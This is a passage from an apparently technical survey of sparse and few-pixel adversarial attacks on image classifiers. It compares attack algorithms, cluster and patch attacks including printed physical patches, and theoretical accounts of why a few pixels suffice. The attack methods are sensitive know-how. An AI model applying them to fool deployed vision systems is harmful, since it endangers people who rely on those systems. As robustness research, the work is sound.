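Suppose the attack can change three pixels, the margin is 0.30, and the contributions of the changed pixels are 0.20, 0.05 and −0.02. Their chances of removal are 6%, 30% and 64%, so the attack will probably restore the third pixel, which seems to be raising the margin. As a replacement, it draws a pixel with colour values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and gradients −0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Given the signs of the gradients, it makes this pixel pure red, which should lower the margin by 0.043. With the 0.02 from restoring the third pixel, the predicted margin is 0.237. The attack keeps the swap if the true margin is 0.28, even though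 the prediction was far off, but rejects it if the margin is 0.31.

At first, the attack swaps 80% of its allowed pixels at each step. It halves that share at fixed points in the search until it swaps one pixel at a time. With a budget of five pixels, for example, it swaps four, then two, then one. The search stops as soon as the model's answer is wrong.

### What the gradient adds, and what the loss adds

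The same study changed one rule of the attack at a time to see which mattered. Changing the acceptance rule had by far the largest effect. Across five CIFAR-10 settings and five ImageNet models, a version that accepted every step failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more images. Robust accuracy rose from 6.0% to 17.5% on the standard CIFAR-10 network with five pixels, and from 3.3% to 27.3% on the standard ResNet-50 with 50 pixels.

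This is partly because useful swaps are rare. On CIFAR-10 images that the standard network still classified correctly after almost 1,000 steps, the estimated chance that a single swap would lower the margin was between 0.2% and 0.4%. At that stage, an attack that accepts every swap makes hundreds of harmful or useless swaps for each one that lowers the margin.

The gradient contributed much less. An earlier version of the attack failed on 5.8% of images on the same CIFAR-10 network. The failure rate rose to 6.7% when the attack gave new pixels random extreme colours. It was 6.4% when the attack chose pixels at random but kept the gradient's colours, a difference small enough to be chance. Without any gradient, it was 7.1%. Most of the attack's success on this network therefore comes from careful trial and error, and an attacker who sees only the class scores loses little.

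The rule against repeated proposals made almost no difference on either standard network, but it mattered more on several robust models, where the pixels ranked highest by gradient are often bad choices.

Gradient-guided Random Search matched sparse-AutoAttack to within one percentage point, or beat it, in 17 of the 18 main comparisons, and was significantly stronger in eight. It is also faster. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, it attacked 1,000 images in 138 seconds, while the three older attacks took 527 seconds when each ran on every image.

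### How many pixels does a standard model need?

The table shows robust accuracy. In the last column, an image counts as broken if either method breaks it. The CIFAR-10 rows for three and eight pixels come from the earlier version of the new search.

| Model | Pixels | Share of the image | Gradient-guided search | Sparse-AutoAttack | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3 | 0.29% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 19.1% |
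| | 5 | 0.49% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| | 8 | 0.78% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| | 10 | 0.98% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20 | 0.04% | 17.2% | 17.6% | 15.0% |
| | 50 | 0.10% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| | 100 | 0.20% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Success rates also depend on how accurate the model is without an attack. Zhong and Liu's own standard ResNet-18 classified 93.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If the attacked network is about as accurate, the new search succeeds on roughly 77% of correctly classified images with three pixels, 94% with five and 99% with eight. The median such image then needs at most three pixels.

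Changing five pixels instead of one turns an attack that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. One-pixel searches changed the answers of three older networks on 23% to 35% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. Those networks and searches differed from the newer ones, so comparing the figures gives only a rough measure of the increase.

Fooling a model takes more changed pixels on ImageNet photographs than on CIFAR-10 images, but a smaller share of the image. Robust accuracy falls to around 20% when three pixels are changed on CIFAR-10 and when about 20 pixels are changed on ImageNet, which is nearly seven times as many pixels but about a seventh of the share. The two models also differ in design and number of classes, so image size may not explain all of the difference.

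These figures are all upper limits on robustness. The combined column shows that each method misses images that the other breaks. Repeating the search with a different random start also breaks more images. Two runs of the earlier version reduced robust accuracy at five pixels from 5.8% to 4.6%, so some images had survived only by chance.

Both networks in the table are convolutional. The study also includes attacks on vision transformers, but only ones trained to resist dense noise, so it gives no pixel count for a standard transformer.

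### Why weaker attacks made models look robust

The choice of attack matters most when the budget is small. The next table compares seven attacks on the same two standard models.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | ImageNet, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | 6.0% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 6.8% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| Sparse-PGD, selected pixels only | 8.7% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
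| Sparse-PGD, all pixels | 18.6% | 4.0% | 21.9% |
| PGD₀ | 23.5% | 6.2% | 48.2% |
| σ-zero | 26.7% | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| GreedyPixel | 61.1% | 36.8% | 42.2% |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network with σ-zero alone would give a robust accuracy of 26.7% at five pixels, more than four times the figure from the best attacks. GreedyPixel, a 2025 method, would make most images look safe. It ranks the pixels once, using the gradient of the original image, and then sets them in that order without replacing any. Its poor result shows how much the other attacks gain by revising their choices.

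Part of σ-zero's problem is that it minimises the number of changed colour values, not pixels, and has no pixel budget. It scores six changed values in six different pixels as better than nine in three pixels, although only the second meets a five-pixel limit. This mismatch matters less when the limit is generous, which may be why σ-zero does much better on ImageNet with 50 pixels.

When Cinà and colleagues counted changed values instead, σ-zero was the strongest attack in 17 of 18 comparisons with Sparse-RS, PGD₀ and both versions of Sparse-PGD. With a limit of 100 changed values on the standard ImageNet ResNet-18, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images and Sparse-RS on 89.3%. They also limited Sparse-RS to 2,000 evaluations, while the newer study allowed 10,000. The ranking of few-pixel attacks therefore depends on both what a study counts and how long it lets the attacks search.

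PGD₀ does stay within the pixel budget, so its high robust accuracy in the table probably reflects the trimming problem, but its settings seem to matter too. Croce and colleagues measured an 81.2% error on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 50 pixels, which is a robust accuracy of 18.8%, far below the 48.2% in the table. For Sparse-RS, they measured a robust accuracy of 4.2%, close to the 5.3% here. The networks in the two studies may have been trained differently, but since the Sparse-RS results are so close, most of the difference for PGD₀ probably comes from how it was run in each study.

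## What changes when the altered pixels must lie next to each other?

An attack usually becomes weaker when its pixels must be grouped. A cluster attack may change a solid block, a whole row or column, a frame along the border, or several small groups. An attack that can place its pixels anywhere could make the same changes, so the best cluster can never beat the best unrestricted choice of the same number of pixels. In studies that tested both on the same model, attackers typically needed two to eight times as many pixels when they had to group them. In return, they can print the change or stick it on an object.

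### From positions to pixels

An attack that works with groups has to count groups instead of pixels. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) divides the image into groups $G_1, \dots, G_m$ and counts those in which anything changes:

$$\|\delta\|_{2,0} = \big|\{\, i : \|\delta_{G_i}\| \neq 0 \,\}\big|$$

A group counts the same whether the attacker changes one of its pixels or all of them. But if the groups overlap, the same changed pixels can be covered by several combinations of groups, and finding the smallest combination is difficult in general.

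Zhong and Liu avoid this problem by choosing the positions of the groups first and working out the pixels from them. For blocks of r by r pixels, their structured version of Sparse-PGD keeps a grid v with one entry for every position where a block fits. The entry is 1 if the attack uses that position and 0 otherwise. The pixel mask is then

$$m = \min\big(\text{TConv}(v, k),\, 1\big)$$

Here k is an r by r square of ones. TConv, a transposed convolution, places a copy of k at every chosen position in the image and adds up the copies. Where copies overlap, the minimum reduces the sum to 1.

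A 4 by 4 image has nine positions for a 2 by 2 block. Suppose the attack chooses the top left position and the one diagonally below it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&2&1&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two blocks share one pixel, so seven pixels change. To choose positions, the attack gives each one a score and updates that score with the sum of the mask gradients of all pixels in the block at that position. Other stamps produce rows, columns, stars or letters, and a single-pixel stamp gives the ordinary few-pixel attack.

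In other methods, the search determines the shape of the cluster. Heshmati and colleagues slide a window across the image, as *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) did earlier, and penalise the number of windows that contain a change. On CIFAR-10, they use windows of 4 by 4 pixels and move them one pixel at a time, so changing a pixel away from the border affects 16 windows. Changing a second pixel directly beside it affects only 4 more, while changing a distant one affects another 16, so a neighbouring change adds less to the penalty.

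*GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) grows clusters from the first few changed pixels. The attack sets a penalty for changing each pixel, and after every step it lowers the penalty near changed pixels and raises it elsewhere. If the penalty falls by 20% per step near a changed pixel and rises by 11% per step far from it, then after ten steps the penalty is 11% of its original value for the nearby pixel and 284% for the distant one. The attack then holds the set of pixels fixed and looks for small colour changes within it.

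This attack succeeded on all 10,000 test images for each of three standard models. It changed an average of 42 pixels in 1.7 clusters for a CIFAR-10 ResNet, 1,629 pixels in 8.4 clusters for an ImageNet ResNet-50, and 941 pixels in 5.1 clusters for a vision transformer. The ResNet-50 perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 1.50. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this works out to about 5 levels out of 255 per altered value, so they resemble dense noise confined to 3% of the photograph.

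### The same number of pixels, scattered or connected

Croce and colleagues tested scattered pixels and square blocks on the same VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using only class scores and at most 10,000 queries per image. Changing 50 scattered pixels fooled VGG-16 on 97.6% of the ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly, and ResNet-50 on 94.6%. Changing a block of 20 by 20 pixels, which the search could place anywhere, fooled them on only 87.8% and 79.5%, although the block has eight times as many pixels. Since 150 scattered pixels fooled both networks every time, 400 would too, so the block's success rates are 12 and 20 percentage points lower at equal pixel count. When the attack could use gradients, a block of the same size fooled VGG-16 on 98.3% of the photographs, but ResNet-50 still on only 82.2%.

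A two-pixel-wide frame around the image contains 1,776 pixels, and the attacker cannot choose where to put it. Without gradients, the attack succeeded on 90.2% of images for VGG-16 and 94.0% for ResNet-50. With gradients, it succeeded on every image for both networks. Both can therefore be fooled without changing the main object.

Zhong and Liu compared attacks that change scattered pixels with attacks that change nearly the same number of grouped pixels. The table shows robust accuracy for a standard model and for one trained against few-pixel attacks. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

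| Altered pixels | Number | Standard model | Model trained on few-pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10**, no attack | 0 | 93.9% | 89.8% |
| Scattered | 20 | 0.0% | 61.7% |
| Two 3 × 3 blocks | 18 | 1.7% | 46.7% |
| One 5 × 5 block | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| One row | 32 | about 1% | about 55% |
| **ImageNet-100**, no attack | 0 | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| Scattered | 200 | 0.0% | 61.2% |
| Two 10 × 10 blocks | 200 | 4.0% | 10.0% |
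| One row | 224 | 5.2% | 65.8% |

Scattered pixels are slightly stronger than blocks on the standard models, although nearly every attack succeeds at these sizes. Blocks appear much stronger on the specially trained models, but only because the search for scattered pixels missed many changes that would have worked. An attacker who can alter any 200 pixels could choose the ones in the two blocks, so the ImageNet-100 model's true robust accuracy against 200 scattered pixels is at most about 10%. The search must have missed successful changes on about half of the images.

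Blocks are easier to search for than scattered pixels because there are far fewer possible placements. Two 10 by 10 blocks can be placed in an ImageNet photograph in about a billion ways, compared with about 10⁵⁶⁵ ways for 200 free pixels. A block's score also adds up the gradients of 100 pixels, which probably cancels some of the errors that make single-pixel gradients unreliable.

Heshmati and colleagues provide a clearer comparison because they looked for the fewest pixels that would fool a model. For each standard model, the table gives the lowest average number of pixels among the attacks that fooled it on every image. The attacks in the last two columns also kept the colour changes small, with the largest change in each image averaging about 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

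| Model | Scattered, any colour | Grouped, any colour | Scattered, small changes | Grouped, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 6 | 15 | 48 | 101 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 98 | 666 | 739 | 1,342 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 170 | 374 | 459 | 1,249 |

Grouping the altered pixels multiplies the number needed by 1.8 to 6.8. These factors are uncertain because the grouped attacks are designed to affect few windows rather than few pixels, and better searches would probably lower all of the counts. For the transformer, the grouped figure of 374 comes from Sadiku and colleagues' attack. Heshmati and colleagues report an average of 860 pixels for their own attack, but they give the same number for the windows it affects. The match is almost certainly an error, since even one pixel normally lies in dozens of windows.

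The main disadvantage of a cluster is that the attacker can't choose each pixel freely. Suppose four pixels in different parts of the image can each lower the margin by 0.10, and every other pixel by 0.02. Changing the four strong pixels lowers the margin by 0.40. A 2 by 2 block can include only one of them, so it lowers the margin by 0.16. If the four strong pixels formed a 2 by 2 block, the block would also lower the margin by 0.40.

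Clusters also affect fewer of the small windows that a convolutional network's early layers process. With 3 by 3 windows, 25 isolated pixels can affect 225 windows, but a 5 by 5 block affects only 49. The block fills nine of those windows and so determines what the network detects there, while an isolated pixel supplies only a ninth of any window. An attacker can therefore use a cluster to imitate a small piece of texture or part of an object, which helps when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. In the experiments on standard models, this advantage did not make up for being unable to place each pixel freely.

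### Patches for one image and patches for any image

An image-specific cluster is computed for one picture, while a universal patch has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) tested both on Inception v3, a convolutional ImageNet network. They placed a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the 299 by 299 image, near a corner to avoid covering the main object.

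In the image-specific test, the patch could contain values outside the range of real colours. The patch made the network choose a particular wrong class in 91% of about 100 trials, and some wrong class in 98%. But when the patch was moved by one pixel, the network returned to its original answer with high confidence. The patch also failed on other images unless the researchers copied part of the surrounding picture along with it.

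To make a universal patch, Karmon and colleagues placed the same patch on a different random image and at a different random position in every step of the search. They made patches for 14 target classes and tested each on 100 new images:

| Result on new images | Values outside the colour range allowed | Valid colours only |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 100% | 78.9% |
| Target class is the top answer | 89% | 74.1% |
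| Target class has at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |

Only the last column describes patches that an image file could contain. Success also depended heavily on the target. With valid colours, the "baseball" patch worked on 98% of banana photographs, but the "volcano" patch worked on only 6%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can imitate a local texture more easily than a large overall shape.

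A patch that works on any image may still fail on another model. Croce and colleagues computed universal patches of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, with gradients from one network and tried them on another. Patches made for VGG-16 succeeded on 99.6% of new images on that network and 0.0% on ResNet-50. Patches made for ResNet-50 succeeded on 94.9% on that network and 3.3% on VGG-16. The best universal patches made with direct access to the target model's scores, but without gradients, reached 72.9% on VGG-16 and 30.4% on ResNet-50.

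### Printed patches and damaged screens

An attacker can print a connected patch and put it in front of a camera, whereas 50 separate pixels would have to line up with the camera's pixel grid. The printed patch still has to survive changes in angle, distance and lighting. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) describes how Brown and colleagues dealt with this in 2017. In each step, they applied a transformation t, such as a rotation, to the patch p and placed it at a location l in an image x. They then adjusted the patch to make the target class ŷ more likely on average:

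$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\big]$$

The function A produces the image with the transformed patch in place. A patch must be larger to work across all these conditions. Karmon and colleagues report that Brown's patches had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions, even when the attacker knew the model. A disguised version had to cover about 35%.

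Physical clusters need not be square, and an image may contain more than one. A faulty line in a display or camera sensor changes a row or column, and Zhong and Liu's row attack shows how much damage that could do in the worst case. It does not show how often real faults cause errors, because it sets every pixel in the row to a colour that helps mislead the model. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) proposes a defence, based on a vision transformer, against attacks that place several patches in the same image.

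Zhong and Liu also combined a fixed shape with a limit on the colour change to make what they call "adversarial watermarks". On ImageNet-100, a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels reduced a standard ResNet's accuracy from 83.0% to 2.0% with changes of at most 8/255. A circle of 208 pixels reduced accuracy to 44.2% at the same limit and to 8.8% at a limit of 64/255. A large enough cluster can therefore work with changes to each pixel as slight as those in ordinary noise that covers the whole image.

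### Do clusters show what the model relies on?

Researchers who develop grouped attacks often argue that the clusters show which parts of an image matter to the model. To test this, Sadiku and colleagues ranked the pixels with JSMA's saliency map, which is based on gradients, and measured how much of the perturbation's Euclidean length fell on the highest-ranked pixels. The share was larger for their grouped attack than for scattered attacks. This is limited evidence because their attack also follows gradients, so a high overlap may show only that two gradient-based methods pick out similar pixels.

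Karmon and colleagues' patches are a counterexample, since they fooled the network from a corner, away from the object. Brown and colleagues had suggested that such patches work by being much more salient to the network than real objects. Karmon and colleagues tested this by changing the whole attacked image in small gradient steps until the network gave the original answer again. If the network had responded only to the patch, most of the changes should have been inside it. In many cases, there was at least as much change outside the patch, and in some the patch changed little.

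The clusters are easier to interpret on robust models. Heshmati and colleagues found that their grouped attack on two robust ImageNet models often added recognisable features of the new class, and that untargeted attacks tended to change the prediction to a class similar to the original. On a standard vision transformer, only some of the changes fell on the object, and even scattered pixels followed the model's grid of input patches, so their positions reflect the model's design as well as the content of the picture.

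## Why can so few pixels be enough?

In the few-pixel tests, the standard models misclassify the median CIFAR-10 image after at most three pixels are changed, and the median ImageNet photograph after at most 20. Theorists have tried to derive such small numbers from the way a classifier divides the space of images. Their arguments lead to different predictions about how the number changes when images are larger or there are more classes, so the measured counts can be used to test them.

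### Two values and a million cells

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) begins with a simplified classifier that divides the input space with hyperplanes. A hyperplane is a flat boundary that splits the space in two, according to whether a weighted sum of the input values is positive or negative. Twenty hyperplanes can cut the space into 2²⁰ cells, about a million, each with its own pattern of 20 signs. The attacker wants to move from a given point to a specific other cell by changing as few input values as possible.

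Suppose three hyperplanes have sums of 2, −1 and 1, and the target cell has the signs −, +, +. One input value has the weights (1, 2, −1) in the three sums, and another has (−2, −1, 3). Changing only one of these values can't reach the target, because any change that lowers the first sum also lowers the second, which has to rise. Raising both values by t adds −t, t and 2t to the sums, so all three signs are right once t exceeds 2.

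The general argument works the same way. If M is the matrix of weights, b the constants and d a change to k values, then

$$M(x + t\,d) + b = (Mx + b) + t\,Md$$

Once t is large enough, the last term determines every sign, so the attacker needs only k values whose weights can be combined to give the target's pattern of signs.

With random weights, a single value matches a given pattern of 20 signs about once in a million, so changing one value would be enough only in an input with around a million values. When two values are changed, the sums switch sign one after another as the ratio between the changes varies, so each pair produces 40 patterns. An input of 250 values has 31,125 pairs and so about 1.2 million patterns, slightly more than there are cells. If these patterns were independent, they would cover about 70% of the cells. In Shamir and colleagues' experiment they covered about 35%,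 because pairs that share a value also share patterns, but coverage rises quickly towards 100% in larger inputs. By the same count, and again assuming independence, changing three values would need only about 27 dimensions for similar coverage.

### From hyperplanes to networks

Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of a huge number of small regions. Shamir and colleagues use this to give an image x exactly the class scores of any other image y:

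1. Draw a straight line from x to y. The network turns it into a bent path from the scores of x to the scores of y.
2. Choose as many input values as there are classes, and freeze all the others. Within one region, a square matrix links the chosen values to the scores, and it almost always has an inverse.
3. Use the inverse to move the chosen values so that the scores follow the path, and recompute the matrix in each new region.

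Each chosen value counts as one change, however far or often it moves, so the argument works for the number of changed values but not for Euclidean distance. The search can get stuck at the boundary between two regions if the direction given by each region's matrix leads back into the other. Allowing one more value to change gives the search a choice of directions, so the predicted number of changes becomes the number of classes plus one. This isn't a complete proof, because the search may still stall by taking ever smaller steps.

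One test used MNIST, which has ten classes, and a small network trained to 95.7% accuracy. Changing only the 11 pixels that vary most across the training digits turned a 7 into each of the other nine digits. Many runs failed, but some succeeded for every target. With ten pixels, the search never succeeded.

An untargeted attack only has to make any one wrong score the highest, which is much easier than matching all ten scores. In a linear classifier with no limit on pixel values, changing a single pixel would almost always be enough. The pixel's weights differ between classes, so a large enough change raises some wrong class's score above the correct one. It is then harder to explain why changing one pixel usually fails on real images.

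### What changes when colours have limits

The argument assumes that t can grow without limit. In the example with three sums, t must exceed 2, but on a scale from 0 to 1 no colour value can change by more than 1. Values in an 8-bit file likewise can't go below 0 or above 255. This limits how much each pixel can lower the margin, so the number of pixels needed depends on the size of the margin. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't apply directly to images, and leave open how many more values an attacker would need to change if each change had to be smaller.

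For small networks, computers can now prove that no few-pixel attack with valid colours exists. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) computes a lower limit on the margin for a whole group of possible changes. If the limit is above zero, no change in the group can fool the network. Otherwise, the method splits the group, for example by fixing the position of one changed pixel, and tries again. The table shows the results for a convolutional MNIST network and 94 digits that it classifies correctly.

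| Pixels the attacker may change | Known attack | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 84 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 74 | 0 |
| 5 | 27 | 67 | 0 |
| 6 | 32 | 55 | 7 |

More than half of these digits need at least seven changed pixels. The network may have had some robust training, so it may not be typical, but the result shows that a handful of valid pixels is not always enough to fool a network. The sample for a CIFAR-10 network had only nine images, of which four had known three-pixel attacks, four were provably safe and one remained undecided.

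Shamir and colleagues also argued that adversarial training should have no effect on whether few-pixel examples exist. Two networks in *FocusBranch* allow a rough check, since one is a version of the other trained against few-pixel changes. Five-pixel attacks were known for 31 of 99 digits before this training and 30 of 100 after it, which fits the prediction. However, Deng and colleagues could prove 61 digits safe after the training, up from 47. The training may have made the network easier to analyse without making it much safer, but the digits with neither a known attack nor a proof of safety could still change this comparison.

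### The square root of the number of pixels

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, keep every value between 0 and 1 from the start. Their theorem covers any classifier, and any class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. Draw a random image from that class. The probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that changing at most k of its n pixels flips the answer, is at least

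$$1 - 2U e^{-k^2/n}$$

Here U measures how concentrated the class is. It equals 1 if every possible image is equally likely and grows as the class is concentrated in a smaller part of the space.

The proof compares volumes. Images with other labels fill at least half of the cube of possible images. When the number of dimensions n is large, changing a few coordinates is enough to move almost any point of the cube into a set that large. The points that need more than k changes have a total volume of at most $2e^{-k^2/n}$. The safe images of the class, which keep their label however k coordinates are changed, are all among these points, so their probability is at most that volume times U, the upper bound on the class's probability density.

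The inequality also holds if a colour pixel counts as a single coordinate. The square root of n is then the side of a square image, 32 for CIFAR-10 and 224 for ImageNet. With U = 1, the theorem guarantees that 38 pixels are enough for half of the CIFAR-10 images, and 264 for half of the ImageNet photographs. Attacks on standard models need less than a tenth as many pixels. This is consistent with the theorem, which has to hold even for the best possible classifier, because real classifiers can be much worse.

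The bigger problem is U. With U = 1, the images would look like static. If a class of 28 by 28 grey images instead keeps each pixel within one half of the brightness range, U is 2⁷⁸⁴, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless the attacker may change more than 653 of the 784 pixels. Shafahi and colleagues discuss this limitation themselves. They also enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this makes the digits no more vulnerable in principle, because U rises just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than their size.

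*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) proves that if each class occupies its own small region, and the regions are more than 2k pixels apart, then a classifier exists that resists changes to k pixels. The paper also builds a classifier that stores boxes, each with a permitted range for every pixel, and gives an image the label of the box that it violates in the fewest pixels. Suppose an image violates the nearest box in 10 pixels and the nearest box of any other class in 40. The gap is 30, and each changed pixel can close it by at most two, so changing any 14 pixels cannot change the label.

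On MNIST, at least half of the test digits were correctly classified and provably safe against changes to 13 pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the same was true for changes to 22 pixels. A classifier can therefore withstand changes to far more than a handful of pixels in a digit, and the weakness of many digit networks comes from what they learned. It is less clear whether this extends to photographs, because the boxes are hard to learn for more complicated images.

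Measurements with other norms also suggest that geometry explains only part of the problem. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much vulnerability to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes is unavoidable for real image collections. In most settings, the best robust models were far more vulnerable than this estimate. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used tighter estimates and concluded that this kind of geometry is not the main cause of adversarial examples. Neither result gives a limit on the number of pixels.

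### Random pixels and chosen pixels

Fawzi and colleagues start from the distance between an image and the boundary. They ask how much longer the route becomes if the attacker may move only within a random subspace, a set of s directions out of d. In a linear classifier, only the part of the gradient inside the subspace helps. A random subspace captures about s/d of the gradient's squared length, so the distance grows from r to

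$$r_s \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{s}}\; r$$

If a change can use only one direction in a hundred, it must be ten times as long as when every direction is available. The formula also held on four neural networks, where the measured average was at most 10% above the prediction for subspaces with as few as one-hundredth of the image's dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is about 31 directions, roughly as many as ten colour pixels provide.

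A set of k random pixels behaves like such a subspace if the gradient is spread evenly over the image, which lets us compare dense noise and few-pixel changes on the same scale. The table does this for a CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 0.25 from the boundary, which is more than the median for a standard model. It lists the Euclidean length each change needs and the maximum length it can have. The changed pixels are mid-grey, so each channel can move by up to 0.5.

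| Permitted change | Length needed | Length available |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen noise of 8/255 on every value | 0.25 | 1.74 |
| Random noise of 8/255 on every value | 13.9 | 1.74 |
| 64 random pixels, best colours | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| 20 random pixels, best colours | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 5 random pixels, best colours | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1 random pixel, best colour | 8.0 | 0.87 |

If the attacker can change more pixels, the total change needed to alter the classification shrinks, and the largest change the attacker can make grows. Under these assumptions, the two are equal at about ten pixels, so even randomly placed pixels can be enough if the attacker picks the right colours.

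Chosen pixels do better than random ones because their share of the gradient is larger than their share of the image. Five random pixels hold about 0.5% of the gradient's squared length, which makes the route to the boundary 14 times as long as the shortest one. If the five best pixels hold 10%, the route is 3.2 times as long as the shortest. That is a distance of 0.8, well within the 1.9 available. A single pixel would need to hold 8.3%, about 85 times its even share, unless the image is closer to the boundary.

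The weak point is again the assumption that the boundary is flat. For five pixels, the theorem requires balls touching the boundary to have a radius more than 1,000 times the image's distance from the boundary. SparseFool, the attack by Modas and colleagues, relies on the same assumption and still works, though it changes more pixels than necessary.

### Which prediction fits the counts?

The three accounts make different assumptions, but they can be compared for the median image. The prediction from Fawzi and colleagues' formula uses distances of 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ImageNet, which are both upper limits for standard models.

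| Source of the number | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir and colleagues, targeted, unlimited values | 11 colour values | 1,001 colour values |
| Shafahi and colleagues, U = 1 | 38 pixels | 264 pixels |
| Fawzi and colleagues, even gradient, random mid-grey pixels | about 10 pixels | about 130 pixels |
| Measured, untargeted | at most 3 pixels | at most 20 pixels |

Each pixel has three colour values, so the eleven values for CIFAR-10 fit into four pixels, which is close to the measured count. But the 1,001 values for ImageNet take up at least 334 pixels, far more than untargeted attacks use. The number of classes may matter when the attacker needs one particular answer, but it doesn't explain why it is so easy to make a model give some wrong answer.

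The square root better predicts how the number of changed pixels grows with image size. It predicts seven times as many for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10, since the images are seven times as wide, and the measured number rises nearly sevenfold. An even gradient gives the same factor if the distance to the boundary stays the same, so this match doesn't distinguish Shafahi and colleagues' explanation from Fawzi and colleagues'. With only two networks to compare, it could also be a coincidence.

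### Why is the boundary so close?

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) offers a reason for the short distance to the boundary, which Fawzi and colleagues take as given. Natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. In this account, training first pulls the boundary close to the surface, then bends it into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a short step off the surface, without moving towards real images of another class.

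Their experiments support this for Euclidean distance. While a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary fell quickly early in training and then stopped falling. Attacks restricted to an approximation of the surface needed much larger changes, which often made the image look like the new class. For example, the network classified a plane with shortened wings as a bird. Adding an isolated bright pixel also moves an image away from natural images, so the idea could extend to few-pixel attacks. But the model doesn't predict how many pixels an attack needs or explain why the same perturbation often fools different networks.

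Modas (2022) observed in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that the pixels SparseFool changes tend to coincide with meaningful features of the image. An uneven gradient could explain this if the network is most sensitive where those features are. The 2019 argument of Shamir and colleagues works with almost any set of pixels, so it doesn't explain these positions. The volume argument doesn't identify any pixels, and Vargas and Su's propagation maps don't explain the positions either.

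## How far past the boundary does each kind of attack get?

If an image has only just crossed the decision boundary, a small further change or a slightly different model may restore the right answer. How far past the boundary an attack gets depends on its budget and on when the attacker stops, and many published figures don't separate the two effects.

### Three measures of depth

The most direct measure is the margin after the attack. In the earlier example, the attacked cat photograph had a margin of −0.1, so the wrong class, "dog", led by 0.1.

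Most papers report the confidence in the wrong class instead. If that confidence is p, the correct class can have at most 1 − p, which sets a minimum for the lead:

$$-m(x+\delta) \ge \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A confidence of 60% implies a lead of at least 0.4, and a confidence of 93% implies a lead of at least 2.6. Below 50%, the formula gives no useful minimum, although a class can still win with just over 10% when there are ten classes, or just over 0.1% when there are 1,000. Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the attacked cat photograph's scores by 30 would raise the confidence in "dog" from 50% to 95%. Margins and confidences are therefore safest to compare on the same network.

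The third measure is whether the attacker can produce a chosen class. In the unaltered cat photograph, "dog" was 0.8 behind "cat" and "frog" was 2.9 behind. An attack that can produce only "dog" may have barely crossed the nearest boundary, while one that can produce "frog" has closed a much larger gap.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Attacks that look for the smallest change are designed to stop at the boundary. CornerSearch ends as soon as the classifier's answer changes. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan check for a wrong answer after every round of their local search, which changes five pixels at a time. Croce and Hein point out that projected gradient descent instead keeps raising the loss within its budget. Low confidence in the wrong answer after a smallest-change attack is therefore weak evidence about how much confidence an attack could produce with the same budget.

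Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also ran their search with stricter goals, in which the correct class had to drop out of the network's top two, three or four guesses. These are the results for Network in Network on CIFAR-10:

| Correct class must leave the | Error rate after the attack | Average pixels changed | Confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top guess | 97.9% | 33 | 72% |
| Top two | 80.8% | 64 | 89% |
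| Top three | 70.2% | 69 | 90% |
| Top four | 60.0% | 74 | 90% |

With about twice as many pixels, the confidence rises from 72% to 89%. Selection may explain some of that rise, because the averages cover only successful attacks, which leaves the most resistant images out of the lower rows.

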